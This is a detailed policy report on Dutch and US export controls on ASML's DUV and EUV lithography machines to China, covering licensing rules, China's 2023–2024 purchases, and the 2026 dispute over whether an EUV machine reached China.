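For four years after the EUV refusal began, ASML needed no Dutch licence to sell DUV machines to China. The government then began requiring licences for the best immersion DUV machines in September 2023 and for older immersion models a year later. Both requirements also covered specially designed parts, software and know-how for the machines.

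### Why refusing EUV alone seemed too little

Chinese chipmakers were still free to buy immersion DUV machines and use them for multi-patterning. Schreinemacher explained the government's reasoning in her letter of 8 March 2023, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023), published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. She wrote that continuing advances in chipmaking technology can change how much the export of a machine matters for security, even for machines not yet under export control. She argued that the most advanced immersion machines play a crucial role in making advanced chips when combined with certain technologies from other countries.

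Multi-patterning takes extra etching and deposition as well as extra exposures, and American companies are among the main suppliers of etching and deposition equipment. Laurens Dassen, a Dutch member of parliament for the pro-European party Volt, wrote in parliamentary questions in September 2024 that Chinese companies could make advanced chips only by combining older ASML machines with very advanced American etching technology (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*, 2024). He added that American companies had remained free to export that technology after their government pressed the Dutch over EUV, and that the United States controlled it only in October 2022, after Dutch companies had asked for a level playing field.

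The trade minister, Reinette Klever, replied that she would not discuss talks with foreign partners, and did not dispute Dassen's account. He gave no source for what he said about the role of the Dutch companies. But the dates fit his account, since the American rules of October 2022 came more than three years after the EUV licence lapsed.

### From an American request to an unpublished understanding

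Bloomberg reported in July 2022 that Don Graves, the US deputy commerce secretary, had asked Schreinemacher on 1 June to stop sales of DUV machines to China as well. Dassen asked whether this was true. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over de nieuwe Amerikaanse wet*, Schreinemacher (2022) replied that the conversation was confidential, but said the government took into account that the proposed ban might have economic motives.

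In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' exports of chipmaking equipment to China. The large American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA said they feared losing market share if Dutch and Japanese competitors faced no similar controls, according to Silicon UK's *Japan, Netherlands 'Join US China Chip Sanctions'*. The American government therefore had a commercial reason, as well as a security reason, to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar controls.

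*Het Financieele Dagblad* reported an agreement on 12 December 2022. When asked about it, the government referred members of parliament to a letter of 1 December and a confidential briefing of 8 December, according to the Tweede Kamer (2022). In January 2023 President Biden met separately with Rutte and the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida. At the end of that month Bloomberg reported that the three governments had reached a deal at talks in Washington. According to the summary of that report in Dutch News' *Details of Dutch US chip technology deal sketchy* (2023), the deal would extend some of the American controls to companies such as ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron.

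An American official later confirmed the deal, according to Silicon UK's *US Official Confirms Japan, Netherlands Joined US China Chip Sanctions*. Rutte had already warned that his government would tell the public about any agreement only in a "very limited way". Che noted at the time, in *How US Japan Netherlands agreement chip export restrictions may play out China*, that none of the three governments had disclosed the details.

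ASML (2023) said on 28 January that it understood the governments had taken steps towards an agreement on advanced chipmaking technology, "including but not limited to advanced lithography tools". The governments still had to work out the measures and put them into legislation.

The three governments did not publish the text of their agreement, so outsiders have to infer its content from the national rules that followed. Those rules differed. In October 2023 the United States restricted some ASML machines that the Dutch had left unrestricted a few months earlier. The governments had probably agreed on which kinds of equipment to control but let each country decide which machines to restrict, or else one of them wanted stricter controls than the others had accepted. Outsiders cannot check which explanation is right without the text.

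### The Dutch order of 2023

Schreinemacher signed the Dutch order on 23 June 2023, and the government published it a week later in its gazette, the Staatscourant, as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). It took effect on 1 September. Because Russia could block a change to the Wassenaar list, the Netherlands used a provision of EU law that lets a member state control additional goods for reasons of public security. Other member states may adopt such a control too, but Schreinemacher doubted in her March letter that many would do so quickly, because few of them have any of this equipment to export.

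Under the order, a DUV machine needs a licence to leave the EU if it meets all three of these conditions:

- its light source has a wavelength of 193 nm or longer;
- its minimum resolvable feature size (MRF), calculated with K = 0.25, is 45 nm or less; and
- its overlay is 1.50 nm or less.

For an immersion machine with a numerical aperture of 1.35, the MRF is:

193 × 0.25 / 1.35 = 35.7 nm

With the EU list's K of 0.35, the result for immersion machines was 50.0 nm, which was above the limit and so left them uncontrolled. The Dutch brought them under control by changing K.

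With a K of 0.25, any machine that uses 193 nm light meets the MRF condition if its numerical aperture is at least 1.07. "Dry" DUV machines cannot meet it because they have air rather than water between the lens and the wafer, which limits their numerical aperture to 1 and keeps their MRF above 48 nm. The condition therefore separates immersion machines from dry ones, but it does not distinguish a good immersion machine from an ordinary one.

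The overlay condition does that. Overlay is how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one already on the wafer. The order uses a version called dedicated chuck overlay, for which the same machine prints both patterns. Accurate overlay matters a great deal in multi-patterning, where the second exposure places lines in the gaps left by the first. If the second pattern is 2 nm too far to one side, the gap on that side shrinks by 2 nm and the other grows by 2 nm, so two gaps that should be equal differ by 4 nm. A machine with poor overlay can still print the lines, but more chips will fail.

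In March 2023 the Dutch government announced that it would control the "most advanced" immersion machines. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), ASML said it had no exact definition of the phrase and interpreted it as the NXT:2000i and later models. In June, ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) confirmed that these models would need a licence and that the company's other DUV machines would not.

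The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i therefore stayed free of Dutch control, although they are immersion machines too. Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines* points out that ASML's product brief for the NXT:1980Di recommended it for multiple patterning and "advanced nodes". Multiple patterning was the technique that worried the Dutch. Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* cited a Reuters report that the United States was not satisfied with the Dutch restrictions.

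### Pellicles and other items in the order

The order also covered certain deposition equipment, which affected ASM, another Dutch toolmaker. It included pellicles for EUV masks and the equipment to make them. A pellicle is a thin film that keeps particles off the mask, where they would print as defects on every chip. No Chinese plant had an EUV machine from ASML, so controlling pellicles would mainly hinder an attempt to develop and run China's own EUV machine.

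A new version of the list in September 2024 dropped the equipment for making pellicles but kept the pellicles themselves and the know-how needed to produce them. The ministry gave no reason in its explanatory note.

### How the licensing was meant to work

The ministry expected companies to apply for 24 licences when the order took effect and about 20 a year after that. It estimated that the paperwork would cost all the companies together €188,000 to €334,000 in the first year, which is less than half a percent of the price of one advanced immersion machine.

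The exporter must name the recipient, the end user and the final destination in its application. Customs can also ask for the sales contract and a statement about end use. The minister can revoke a licence if the exporter gave false information or broke the licence conditions. The minister can also revoke it for reasons of national foreign and security policy, even if neither ASML nor its customer has done anything wrong.

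In April 2023, Schreinemacher answered Derk Jan Eppink's questions about the plan (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21)*, 2023). She said applications should be judged one by one because the risk of undesired use differed between transactions, even within one country. The order would have no end date, but a minister could withdraw it if it was no longer needed. Eppink also asked whether countries that make chip equipment should set up something like OPEC, the oil producers' organisation. She answered that the Wassenaar Arrangement already gave them a place to discuss export controls. Unlike OPEC, Wassenaar does not set production targets.

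### The revoked licence

The government granted some licences after 1 September 2023, so ASML could keep delivering advanced immersion machines to China until its licence ran out on 31 December.

On 1 January 2024, ASML announced that the Dutch government had recently revoked part of a licence to ship NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines in 2023, affecting "a small number of customers in China" (*Statement regarding partial revocation export license*, 2024). The machines cost €80 million to €90 million each, and Bloomberg reported that the Dutch had acted under American pressure (Dutch News, *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence*, 2024).

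Dutch News also wrote, misleadingly, that a formal ban on exporting these machines to China began on 1 January. The licence requirement had applied since September and did not change at the turn of the year. The old licence ended then, and ASML did not expect a new one.

In February 2024 the trade minister, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, answered a member of parliament's questions about the revocation, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk (Nieuw Sociaal Contract)* (2024). He would not comment on individual licences or say whether the Americans had asked for the revocation. He said only that the government may sometimes revise an earlier assessment of the risk.

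He did disclose that the government had by then granted "a few" licences to export advanced chip equipment to China. One licence can cover several exports, he said, so the number of licences does not show how many machines ASML delivered.

In 2019 the Dutch government could stop the EUV sale by leaving an application undecided. In 2023 it withdrew permission that it had granted less than four months earlier and that was about to expire anyway. Either it or the Americans must have considered the last few deliveries important enough to disrupt ASML's schedule. ASML and its customers learned that a Dutch licence did not guarantee delivery.

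### How the older machines came under American and then Dutch control

On 17 October 2023 the US government published rules restricting exports of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to certain advanced chip plants in China. The next day Wennink told investors that the restriction would affect only "a handful" of plants, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Holding N.V. (NASDAQ:ASML) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). He also described part of the rules as the American implementation of the agreement with the Netherlands and Japan.

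In 2019 the de minimis rule had reportedly stood in the way of an American veto, because too little of the EUV machine's value came from controlled American parts. The new rules removed that obstacle for these immersion machines. The United States required a licence for a machine with any amount of controlled American content if it was going to a plant that made advanced chips, unless the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list.

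The Dutch used that exception. On 6 September 2024 they published the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), an amendment that extended the export license requirement to immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, effective the next day. In its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), ASML said it would now apply to the Dutch government rather than the US government for licenses to export the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The company called this a technical change and expected no effect on its results.

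Klever justified the expansion on security grounds, saying that technological advances had increased the risks of exporting these machines (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). A Reuters story carried by XM, *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, described the decision as a practical move that should ease some of the tension between the Dutch and US governments.

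Both explanations may be true. The machines had not changed, but experience with them had grown. But the American exception gave the Dutch a strong reason to act even if their view of the risks had stayed the same. By adding the machines to their own list, they regained control over ASML's exports of them.

The American rule applied only to certain Chinese plants, while the Dutch one applies to any buyer outside the EU. More sales therefore needed a licence after September 2024, although the Dutch could approve sales to ordinary plants. The ministry expected only nine extra applications at first and five a year after that.

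### The amendments of 2025

The next amendment, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), appeared on 15 January 2025 and took effect on 1 April. It mostly covered deposition, cleaning and inspection equipment, but several additions were closely related to lithography.

The extended controls covered equipment that raises the output of a controlled DUV machine by at least 1%, measured in wafers per hour. Without this rule, a Chinese chipmaker could have bought upgrades for machines it already owned instead of buying new machines. A cap on EUV deliveries would have the same gap if it counted machines but not upgrades.

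The amendment also added controls on software that uses computer models to predict and improve how a pattern on a DUV mask will print, and on instruments that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm. A chipmaker needs such measurements to correct misalignment between exposures, so these controls also make multi-patterning harder.

In November 2025 the EU added part of the Dutch national list to Annex I. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) then amended the national list, removing pellicles and immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less because Annex I now covered them. The older immersion machines and the upgrades that raise output stayed on the national list.

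| ASML machines | From 1 September 2023 | From 7 September 2024 | From 15 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2000i and later immersion models | Dutch national list | Dutch national list | EU list |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | No Dutch licence needed; US licence for some Chinese plants under the rules of October 2023 | Dutch national list | Dutch national list |
| Dry DUV | No Dutch licence needed | No Dutch licence needed | No Dutch licence needed |

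The division matters mainly for used machines. An owner in Germany needs a licence under the common EU list to send an NXT:2050i to China, but not to send an NXT:1980i, and the Dutch order covers only exports from the Netherlands. Germany could require a licence on the basis of the Dutch list, but it does not have to.

### Spare parts and service

Lithography machines need regular maintenance, and ASML keeps earning money from them long after the sale. Service and upgrades brought in €6.5 billion worldwide in 2024, according to ASML (2025).

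Dutch controls apply to this work by covering what an engineer needs to do it. From the beginning, the order covered parts specially designed for the listed machines, software for those machines and the technology necessary to use them. Schreinemacher told parliament in April 2023 that setting up an advanced machine and getting it to work always requires staff from the Netherlands, and that this also requires export licences. The order does not cover ordinary parts that were not specially designed for a controlled machine.

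In September 2024, the Dutch government extended its export controls to the older immersion machines and to parts and service for them. This affected machines already in Chinese plants. ASML had not needed a Dutch licence to sell those machines, but it now needed one to send specially designed replacement parts.

American officials were pressing their allies at the time to stop servicing some of the equipment in China. On 29 August 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML's Chinese business faced new Dutch curbs, and Dassen asked Klever whether the government planned to let the spare-parts licences lapse. She answered that a licence requirement did not mean the government would stop granting licences, but she did not say whether it would renew the ones for spare parts or what the Americans had requested.

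Klever added that security interests are decisive in each case. She had not examined exactly how granting or refusing individual licences would affect the competitive position of the Netherlands and the EU, and said these effects played no part in the decisions. That is in tension with her assurance in the same answer that the government also pays attention to business interests, such as a level playing field.

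Licensing parts and service gives the Dutch government some control over DUV machines already in China. It could keep ordinary plants running while refusing parts to a plant that makes chips for the military, if it knows what each plant makes. A complete ban on parts and service, which American lawmakers proposed in 2026, would be simpler to apply but would remove that choice. The EUV refusal has never depended on decisions about parts and service, because ASML has no EUV machines in China to service.

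### What the early announcement cost

Press reports of the agreement appeared seven months before the order took effect and eleven months before ASML's licence ran out. Schreinemacher defended the advance notice in the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), saying that companies needed time to adapt. But it also gave Chinese chipmakers time to buy machines they would soon be unable to get.

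ASML's sales to China rose steeply in 2023. TrendForce gives China's share of sales for the first three quarters of that year, and Counterpoint Research gives it for the fourth. TechNode's *China accounts for nearly half of ASML's Q2 revenue* (2024) gives the figure for the second quarter of 2024, and ASML's own results cover the second half and full year of 2024. Multiplying these shares by ASML's system sales, mostly from ASML's *Financial statements US GAAP Q3 2024* (2024), gives approximate amounts in euros. The figure for China in the first quarter of 2024 is the annual total minus the other three quarters.

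| Quarter | ASML's system sales (€ billion) | China's share | Sales to China (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 5.3 | 8% | 0.4 |
| Q2 2023 | 5.6 | 24% | 1.3 |
| Q3 2023 | 5.3 | 46% | 2.4 |
| Q4 2023 | 5.7 | 39% | 2.2 |
| Q1 2024 | 4.0 | about 48% | 1.9 |
| Q2 2024 | 4.8 | 49% | 2.3 |
| Q3 2024 | 5.9 | 47% | 2.8 |
| Q4 2024 | 7.1 | 27% | 1.9 |

China bought about €6.4 billion worth of machines in 2023, almost three times as much as in 2022, and about €8.9 billion in 2024.

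Many reports attributed the jump to stockpiling. BNN Bloomberg's *ASML's orders fall amid continued slump in semiconductor sector* reported in October 2023 that Chinese chipmakers had increased their orders ahead of the controls. Evertiq cited a report that the value of China's lithography imports from the Netherlands was 1,050% higher in November 2023 than a year earlier. A single month's figure can be misleading because each machine costs tens of millions of euros. Over the fourth quarter, ASML's sales to China were just under four times the quarterly average for 2022.

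Wennink gave investors a different explanation. Chinese customers had placed most of their orders for 2023 delivery in 2022, and over two years ASML had delivered well under half of what they ordered, because total demand exceeded what it could build. When customers elsewhere postponed their purchases in 2023, ASML used the freed capacity to work through the Chinese backlog.

ASML's order figures support Wennink, though the company had an interest in calling the sales ordinary business. In the third quarter of 2023, it delivered €2.4 billion of machines to China, while customers worldwide ordered only €2.1 billion of non-EUV equipment. Even if every new order came from China, some of the delivered machines must have been ordered earlier.

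Delivery times support the same conclusion. Wennink said in January 2024 that customers order 12 to 18 months ahead, according to AllMind's *ASML Q4 2023 Earnings Call* (2024). A chipmaker that ordered a machine in response to the Dutch announcement of March 2023 would normally have received it between March and September 2024. By then ASML no longer expected to get licences for the NXT:2000i and later models. The chipmaker could have received one of these machines in time only by taking a delivery slot that another customer had given up. This was possible in 2023 but must have limited how many machines were bought this way.

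The backlog does not rule out stockpiling, though. Chinese chipmakers knew in 2022 that more controls might follow, since Bloomberg reported the American request in July and the United States issued its own rules in October. An order from the second half of that year could be both part of the backlog and a precaution. The order dates show that the Dutch announcement of 2023 did not cause most of the purchases, but they are weak evidence of how much a more general fear of controls contributed.

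ASML's estimate of its losses helps to set an upper limit on the number of machines sold because of the early announcement. The company expected the Dutch and American controls together to affect sales equal to 10% to 15% of its Chinese system revenue in 2023, or roughly €0.6 billion to €1.0 billion. That is about seven to twelve advanced immersion machines at €80 million to €90 million each. This count is only approximate, because the estimate also includes NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i machines for the handful of plants covered by the American controls. The early announcement probably accounted for fewer than this, since Chinese chipmakers had ordered most of the year's machines before 2023.

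The new controls would not have prevented the other 85% to 90% of the purchases in 2023. Sales fell by about 15% in the first quarter of 2024 and then rose to a new high in the third. They should have dropped sharply that year if Chinese chipmakers had merely brought forward purchases to beat the deadline at the end of 2023. TechNode reported that Chinese demand had shifted to DUV machines that were still unrestricted.

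Chinese buyers may have made some of those later purchases to stockpile before the next round of controls. Sales to China fell by almost a third in the fourth quarter of 2024, just after the Dutch began requiring export licenses for the older immersion machines. But a shrinking backlog would also explain the drop, and ASML does not publish enough detail by country and model to separate the two explanations.

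Klever's expansion of the controls in September 2024 took effect a day after publication. Chinese buyers had far less warning than Schreinemacher had given them, and no time to rush through deliveries of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Klever gave longer notice again for the amendment of January 2025, allowing companies eleven weeks to prepare.

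## How anyone can tell that no EUV machine is in China

Outsiders believe that no EUV machine is in China mainly because ASML, which keeps track of every machine it has built, says so. In 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company he was concerned that one had reached China, and ASML had to explain how it knew otherwise. Customers, suppliers and governments can check some of ASML's evidence, but none of them has published such a check.

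### What Lutnick and other officials alleged

Lutnick raised the matter with ASML's senior managers in a series of meetings, at least one of them in April 2026. Bloomberg reported this on 19 June, but summaries of its report differ on how firmly he put it. According to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), he asked whether a machine could have reached China. Gore-Langton writes that he told ASML that Washington believed one could be operating there.

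Other senior officials, speaking anonymously, accused ASML of not acting in good faith. They told Bloomberg they had evidence that the company had shipped EUV-related components to China, along with equipment for transporting EUV machines. They would not show the evidence, calling it too sensitive, and did not say they had proof of an EUV machine in China. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had any.

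The suspicion that a whole EUV machine is in China came without any claim of proof, and the evidence that was claimed concerned other equipment. According to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, published in July, ASML had repeatedly asked for evidence and received none. Some people briefed on the allegation called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded", which gives outsiders little basis for judging it.

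It is not clear why the issue came up when it did. Gore-Langton notes that American officials had raised similar suspicions before, also without evidence. In April, the month of Lutnick's meeting, members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to copy US controls on chipmaking equipment. Doubts about ASML would help the bill's supporters. Loizos (2026), in *The US says ASML’s top chip tool may be in China*, points out that Lutnick's department had also agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, an American company developing a new light source for EUV machines. But xLight is working with ASML, so the investment is weak evidence of a motive. Even if officials did stand to gain from the suspicion, it could still be correct.

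### The list of 340 machines

After the April meeting, ASML made its case to officials in Washington in a document headed "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". According to the document, a copy of which Bloomberg later saw, 314 machines are in operation at customers' plants (the installed base), 26 have been retired, and none of the 340 is in China. The Economist describes the 340 as all the EUV machines ASML has ever produced.

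Such a count soon goes out of date, because ASML sells almost one EUV machine a week. In December 2026, 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, still gave 314, although ASML had probably delivered at least 20 more machines since June.

Customers can check part of the list, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel know how many EUV machines they own and where each one is. A customer that secretly passed a machine to China would have reason to lie about it, but it would also lose a machine it could not quickly replace, because ASML has more orders than it can fill.

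Dutch customs can check another part, because the licence applications should give it a file on every machine that ASML has exported from the EU, although ASML supplied the information. Deliveries within the EU leave no such file. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) includes a photograph of a partly assembled EUV machine in March 2026 at imec, a research laboratory in Leuven, Belgium. ASML could send a machine there from Veldhoven without an export licence.

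It is harder to check that the list is complete. If ASML had built a 341st machine and sold it secretly, no customer or customs officer could discover it by checking the other 340. A supplier might be able to. Zeiss makes the mirrors for every EUV machine, so an unlisted machine would have needed an extra set, and Zeiss could compare its deliveries with ASML's total after allowing for spares. Anyone can make a rougher check by adding up ASML's published sales figures, but those also come from ASML, and the total does not show where the machines are.

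The 26 retired machines are the weakest part of the count. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in an interview reposted by AIChief that machines no longer in use had been dismantled and "came back to us". The former owner can confirm that it gave a machine up, but outsiders have only ASML's word for what happened to the machine and its parts after that. A retired machine needs no servicing and presumably sends no data, so ASML's other evidence does not apply to it. Though an old model, it could still interest engineers who wanted to learn how an EUV machine is built.

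### Remote monitoring

EUV machines in operation communicate with ASML continuously. According to the company's document, ASML can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity".

A machine's connection to ASML is good protection against a customer that tries to move it in secret. The machine would have to go offline for the move, and ASML would want to know why. A network fault or a repair could also cut the connection, but ASML has engineers inside its customers' plants who could soon check. Their presence would also make it hard for a customer to fake data from a machine that had been moved.

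Customers can confirm what their own machines are doing. But no government is publicly known to receive the data from those machines, so officials in Washington and The Hague have to rely on ASML's summary of it.

Monitoring also does little to address the anonymous officials' doubts about ASML's own honesty. It protects ASML from being deceived by a customer, but if ASML itself had delivered a machine to China, the connection would reveal it only to ASML.

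### Moving a machine

ASML's document states that customers "cannot remove, transport, or relocate EUV systems without ASML involvement", because the machines need specialised handling. Silicon Canals cites industry estimates of about 250 crates per machine, carried on several Boeing 747 freighters, and adds that installation takes months. Liu reports that some industry observers ridiculed the idea that 180 tonnes of precision equipment could have reached China unnoticed.

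People outside ASML can check transport more easily than monitoring. Airlines, freight agents, airports and customs offices keep their own records, and an intelligence agency could look for the aircraft or the destination plant. American officials have not published any such records or findings. But most freight records are confidential, so the lack of a public record would not prove much by itself.

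An EUV machine's size would make it hard to smuggle whole in one shipment. It would be easier to hide in pieces sent over several years, perhaps under false descriptions and among the DUV equipment that ASML lawfully ships to China. But somebody would still have had to take the machine apart, pack it and reassemble it in China, and dozens of people in more than one country would probably have known.

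### Keeping a machine running

An EUV machine needs constant adjustment, spare parts and software updates. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that ASML keeps about 10,000 support engineers at its customers' plants, working twelve-hour shifts day and night. An engineer trains for close to a year before working on a machine unsupervised. Much of the skill comes from experience. One engineer felt a barely perceptible distortion in a cooling hose and so caught a fault that would have stopped the machine.

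Some parts also wear out quickly. The collector mirror, which gathers light from the tin plasma, gets dirty from the tin, and ASML has to replace it about once a year, according to Silicon Canals. A Chinese plant with a smuggled machine might get it to work for a while, especially with help from former ASML engineers, but would struggle to keep it in production without a source of new mirrors.

Servicing opens up a check that does not depend on ASML, because an EUV machine cannot make chips alone. Gilli and colleagues describe how few companies supply the rest of an EUV production line:

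- Tokyo Electron has essentially the whole market for the equipment that coats wafers with EUV photoresist and develops it.
- Two or three companies, including Hoya and AGC, make the blank plates for EUV masks.
- Lasertec has a near-monopoly on the equipment that inspects those masks with 13.5 nm light.
- A small group of mostly Japanese companies, such as JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu Chemical, supplies most of the photoresist.

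Nearly all of these suppliers are Japanese, and they know who their customers are. The Japanese government could ask them about unexplained orders without involving ASML or the Netherlands. A buyer might get photoresist through an intermediary, since it comes in bottles, but hiding a purchase of coating and inspection equipment would be much harder. China is trying to develop its own suppliers, which would weaken this check over time.

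This evidence concerns only a machine that makes chips. Chinese engineers could study a disassembled machine in a laboratory without support engineers or photoresist. Gilli and colleagues think the engineers could learn about individual components and some of the overall design this way, but not how to make all the parts work together within tolerances that are often smaller than an atom. A single machine in a laboratory would therefore be much harder to rule out than a production line, but it would be worth much less to China.

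### What the Dutch government has said and what it checks

On the day of the Bloomberg report, the Dutch foreign ministry told Shah and colleagues that it enforced its licence rules very strictly and "steps in where necessary". It did not comment on whether a machine was in China.

Four days later Hoogeveen, a member of parliament for the right-wing party JA21, asked the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, whether the cabinet had known of the allegation beforehand, whether the US government had shared concrete information or evidence, and whether the cabinet had any reason to think the allegation might be well founded. Sjoerdsma answered all three questions together on 10 July. He would not publicly discuss contacts with companies or other countries, including any information that they "do or do not" share about export controls. He wrote that the authorities act when enforcement work gives them reason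 to, and "that is not the case at present".

Parliament therefore did not learn whether the Americans had shown the Dutch anything. Sjoerdsma did agree with Hoogeveen that unproven allegations and foreign pressure should not steer Dutch export controls.

He had been slightly more open with The Economist on 2 July, when he said his government was not currently investigating the American claim. He had just been to Washington, where he tried to convince Lutnick and members of Congress that the Netherlands enforced its controls strictly.

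The ministry has also released the internal memo that went with the answers, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026). In the memo, dated 3 July, officials advised the minister to approve the draft. They wrote that the Bloomberg article shared "geruchten", or rumours, about EUV technology in China, a word that suggests they were sceptical. They did not mention any American evidence or any check of ASML's list, but a one-page cover note would not necessarily do so.

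The checks the Dutch government has publicly described cover licence applications and exports. Sjoerdsma added that the government gives constant attention to compliance in its regular contact with chip equipment companies. He did not say that officials had inspected machines at customers' plants or compared ASML's list with customs records.

They may have done so confidentially. The absence of enforcement action could mean that officials looked into the matter and found nothing wrong, or that nobody had given them anything specific enough to look into. His answer fits both explanations, but only the first would give an outsider independent support for ASML's count.

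### Proving a negative

Gore-Langton quotes Bloomberg's remark that ASML was left to prove a negative. Lutnick could have supported his suspicion with one good piece of evidence, such as a serial number or the address of a plant, but ASML has to account for every machine it has ever made and show that it made no others.

ASML can come closer than most accused companies to proving where all its machines are. Its EUV machines number in the hundreds, each fills a room, and only a few companies own them, so an inspector could visit every plant and read the serial numbers. But no outside body publicly audits the count, so everyone who cites the figure of 340 relies on ASML's own records.

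ASML has a strong financial reason not to sell an EUV machine to China illegally. Loizos reports that the company expected permitted sales to China to provide roughly 20% of its revenue in 2026. An illegal sale would have brought in about €240 million while risking all of that revenue and ASML's standing with every government that licenses its exports.

The same interest would make it awkward for ASML to admit that a machine had gone missing, because a theft by a customer or the loss of a retired machine would embarrass the company and help supporters of tighter controls. There is no sign that this has happened, but the possibility is a reason to want confirmation from someone with less to lose.

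The evidence makes it very unlikely that a complete EUV machine from ASML is producing chips in China. The main reason is that these machines are hard to move and run, which is true whether or not ASML is honest. Overturning that judgement would take specific evidence. As of December 2026, Fouquet was still responding to the allegation by saying that ASML knew the location and condition of every machine, 凤凰网 reported.

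### Parts and transport equipment

It is much less clear whether China has parts for EUV machines. ASML has said that it never sent China any equipment, modules or components "specially designed" for EUV machines. The EU control list uses the same phrase, so ASML was in effect denying that it had sent China any EUV equipment that would have needed a licence. Its statement does not cover parts that fit both EUV and DUV machines, or parts that somebody else sent.

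The dispute over transport equipment may arise from the difference between equipment related to EUV and equipment specific to it. ASML also denied to Bloomberg that it had shipped any EUV-specific equipment. But it delivers many DUV machines to China and needs equipment to move them. If some of that equipment can also carry EUV machines, American officials could consider it EUV-related while ASML truthfully denied that it was EUV-specific. The officials have not named the items, so outsiders cannot tell whether this is what happened.

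According to The Economist, many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had gone to China, but some believed related components could have got there through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Others suspected that the dispute was really about DUV machines and their parts and servicing, most of which ASML could export legally.

ASML's evidence about whole machines is of little use for tracking parts, which send no data to Veldhoven and can travel in ordinary crates. Gilli and colleagues count roughly 700,000 parts in an EUV machine, including those inside its subsystems. ASML told American officials that its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' plants, but that does not cover what a supplier might sell to someone else.

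To check for diverted parts, governments would have to examine the sales of the important suppliers. Germany could do this for mirrors and lasers, and the United States for the parts of the light source made there. Second-hand parts could still escape these checks. Arena's *Stealing Like a State* cites a Reuters report of December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had used parts from older ASML machines, obtained by undisclosed means, in a prototype for China's own EUV machine. Even if the report is right, the parts need not have come from an EUV machine, since Chinese companies have bought DUV machines from ASML for decades.

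### Stolen files and former employees

Knowledge can reach China without any equipment. In the best-documented theft from ASML, a US court ruled in 2018 that XTAL, a Californian competitor set up by former ASML employees, had stolen company secrets. The secrets concerned software that helps chipmakers design masks rather than plans for an EUV machine. In its annual report for 2022, ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. ASML did not consider the loss material to its business, but it reported the incident to the authorities because the employee might have broken export control rules.

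Both cases show that ASML's internal safeguards can fail, and that the public may hear about a theft only when the company sues or reports it. Neither is evidence that anyone in China obtained a design for an EUV machine.

Fouquet told Loizos that ASML had years earlier separated employees who may use EUV technology, documents and training from those who may not. All staff based in China are in the group without access. Because no EUV machine has gone to China, they have none to install or repair, so ASML can keep them away from EUV work without disrupting its business there.

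Dutch officials could check this separation, because exporting the know-how to develop or produce EUV machines also requires a licence. They could ask for ASML's access records and see whether anyone in China had opened a restricted file. They have not published any such check.

The separation does not cover people who worked on EUV elsewhere and then left. The team behind the Shenzhen prototype reportedly included former ASML engineers. ASML told Reuters that it cannot control where former employees work, although confidentiality agreements still bind them. It has won some cases over stolen trade secrets.

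The Economist compares the fear of such leaks to the case of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who stole blueprints from a Dutch laboratory in the 1970s and used them to launch his country's nuclear weapons programme. Gilli and colleagues give reasons to expect less from a theft at ASML. Many of its procedures are not written down, and no single person knows how to make the whole machine. A recruited engineer might still help China solve the problems of one subsystem, and what the engineer remembers would not show up in a count of machines, a customs file or a log of opened documents.

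## Why the Netherlands and ASML have kept the refusal in place, and where they resist

The refusal began under President Trump, continued under President Biden and remains in force in Trump's second term. Dutch governments with quite different politics have also kept it. Sigrid Kaag, a social liberal, was trade minister when the Netherlands licensed the sale in 2018 and also when the licence lapsed a year later. Reinette Klever of the far-right Freedom Party maintained the refusal in 2024, and Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, from Kaag's party, maintains it now.

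The refusal has cost none of these governments much, because ASML has had other buyers for its EUV machines. The MATCH Act, a bill that members of the US Congress introduced in April 2026, would cost far more, because it would stop ASML from selling immersion DUV machines to Chinese chipmakers and restrict the servicing of those already in their plants. ASML and the Dutch government are fighting the bill.

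### The security case

In written answers to parliament on 15 June 2026, Sjoerdsma (2026) said the Netherlands broadly shares its partners' concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology. He described the Dutch approach as surgical and said it aims to prevent proliferation and undesired end use. He wrote that national security considerations are decisive.

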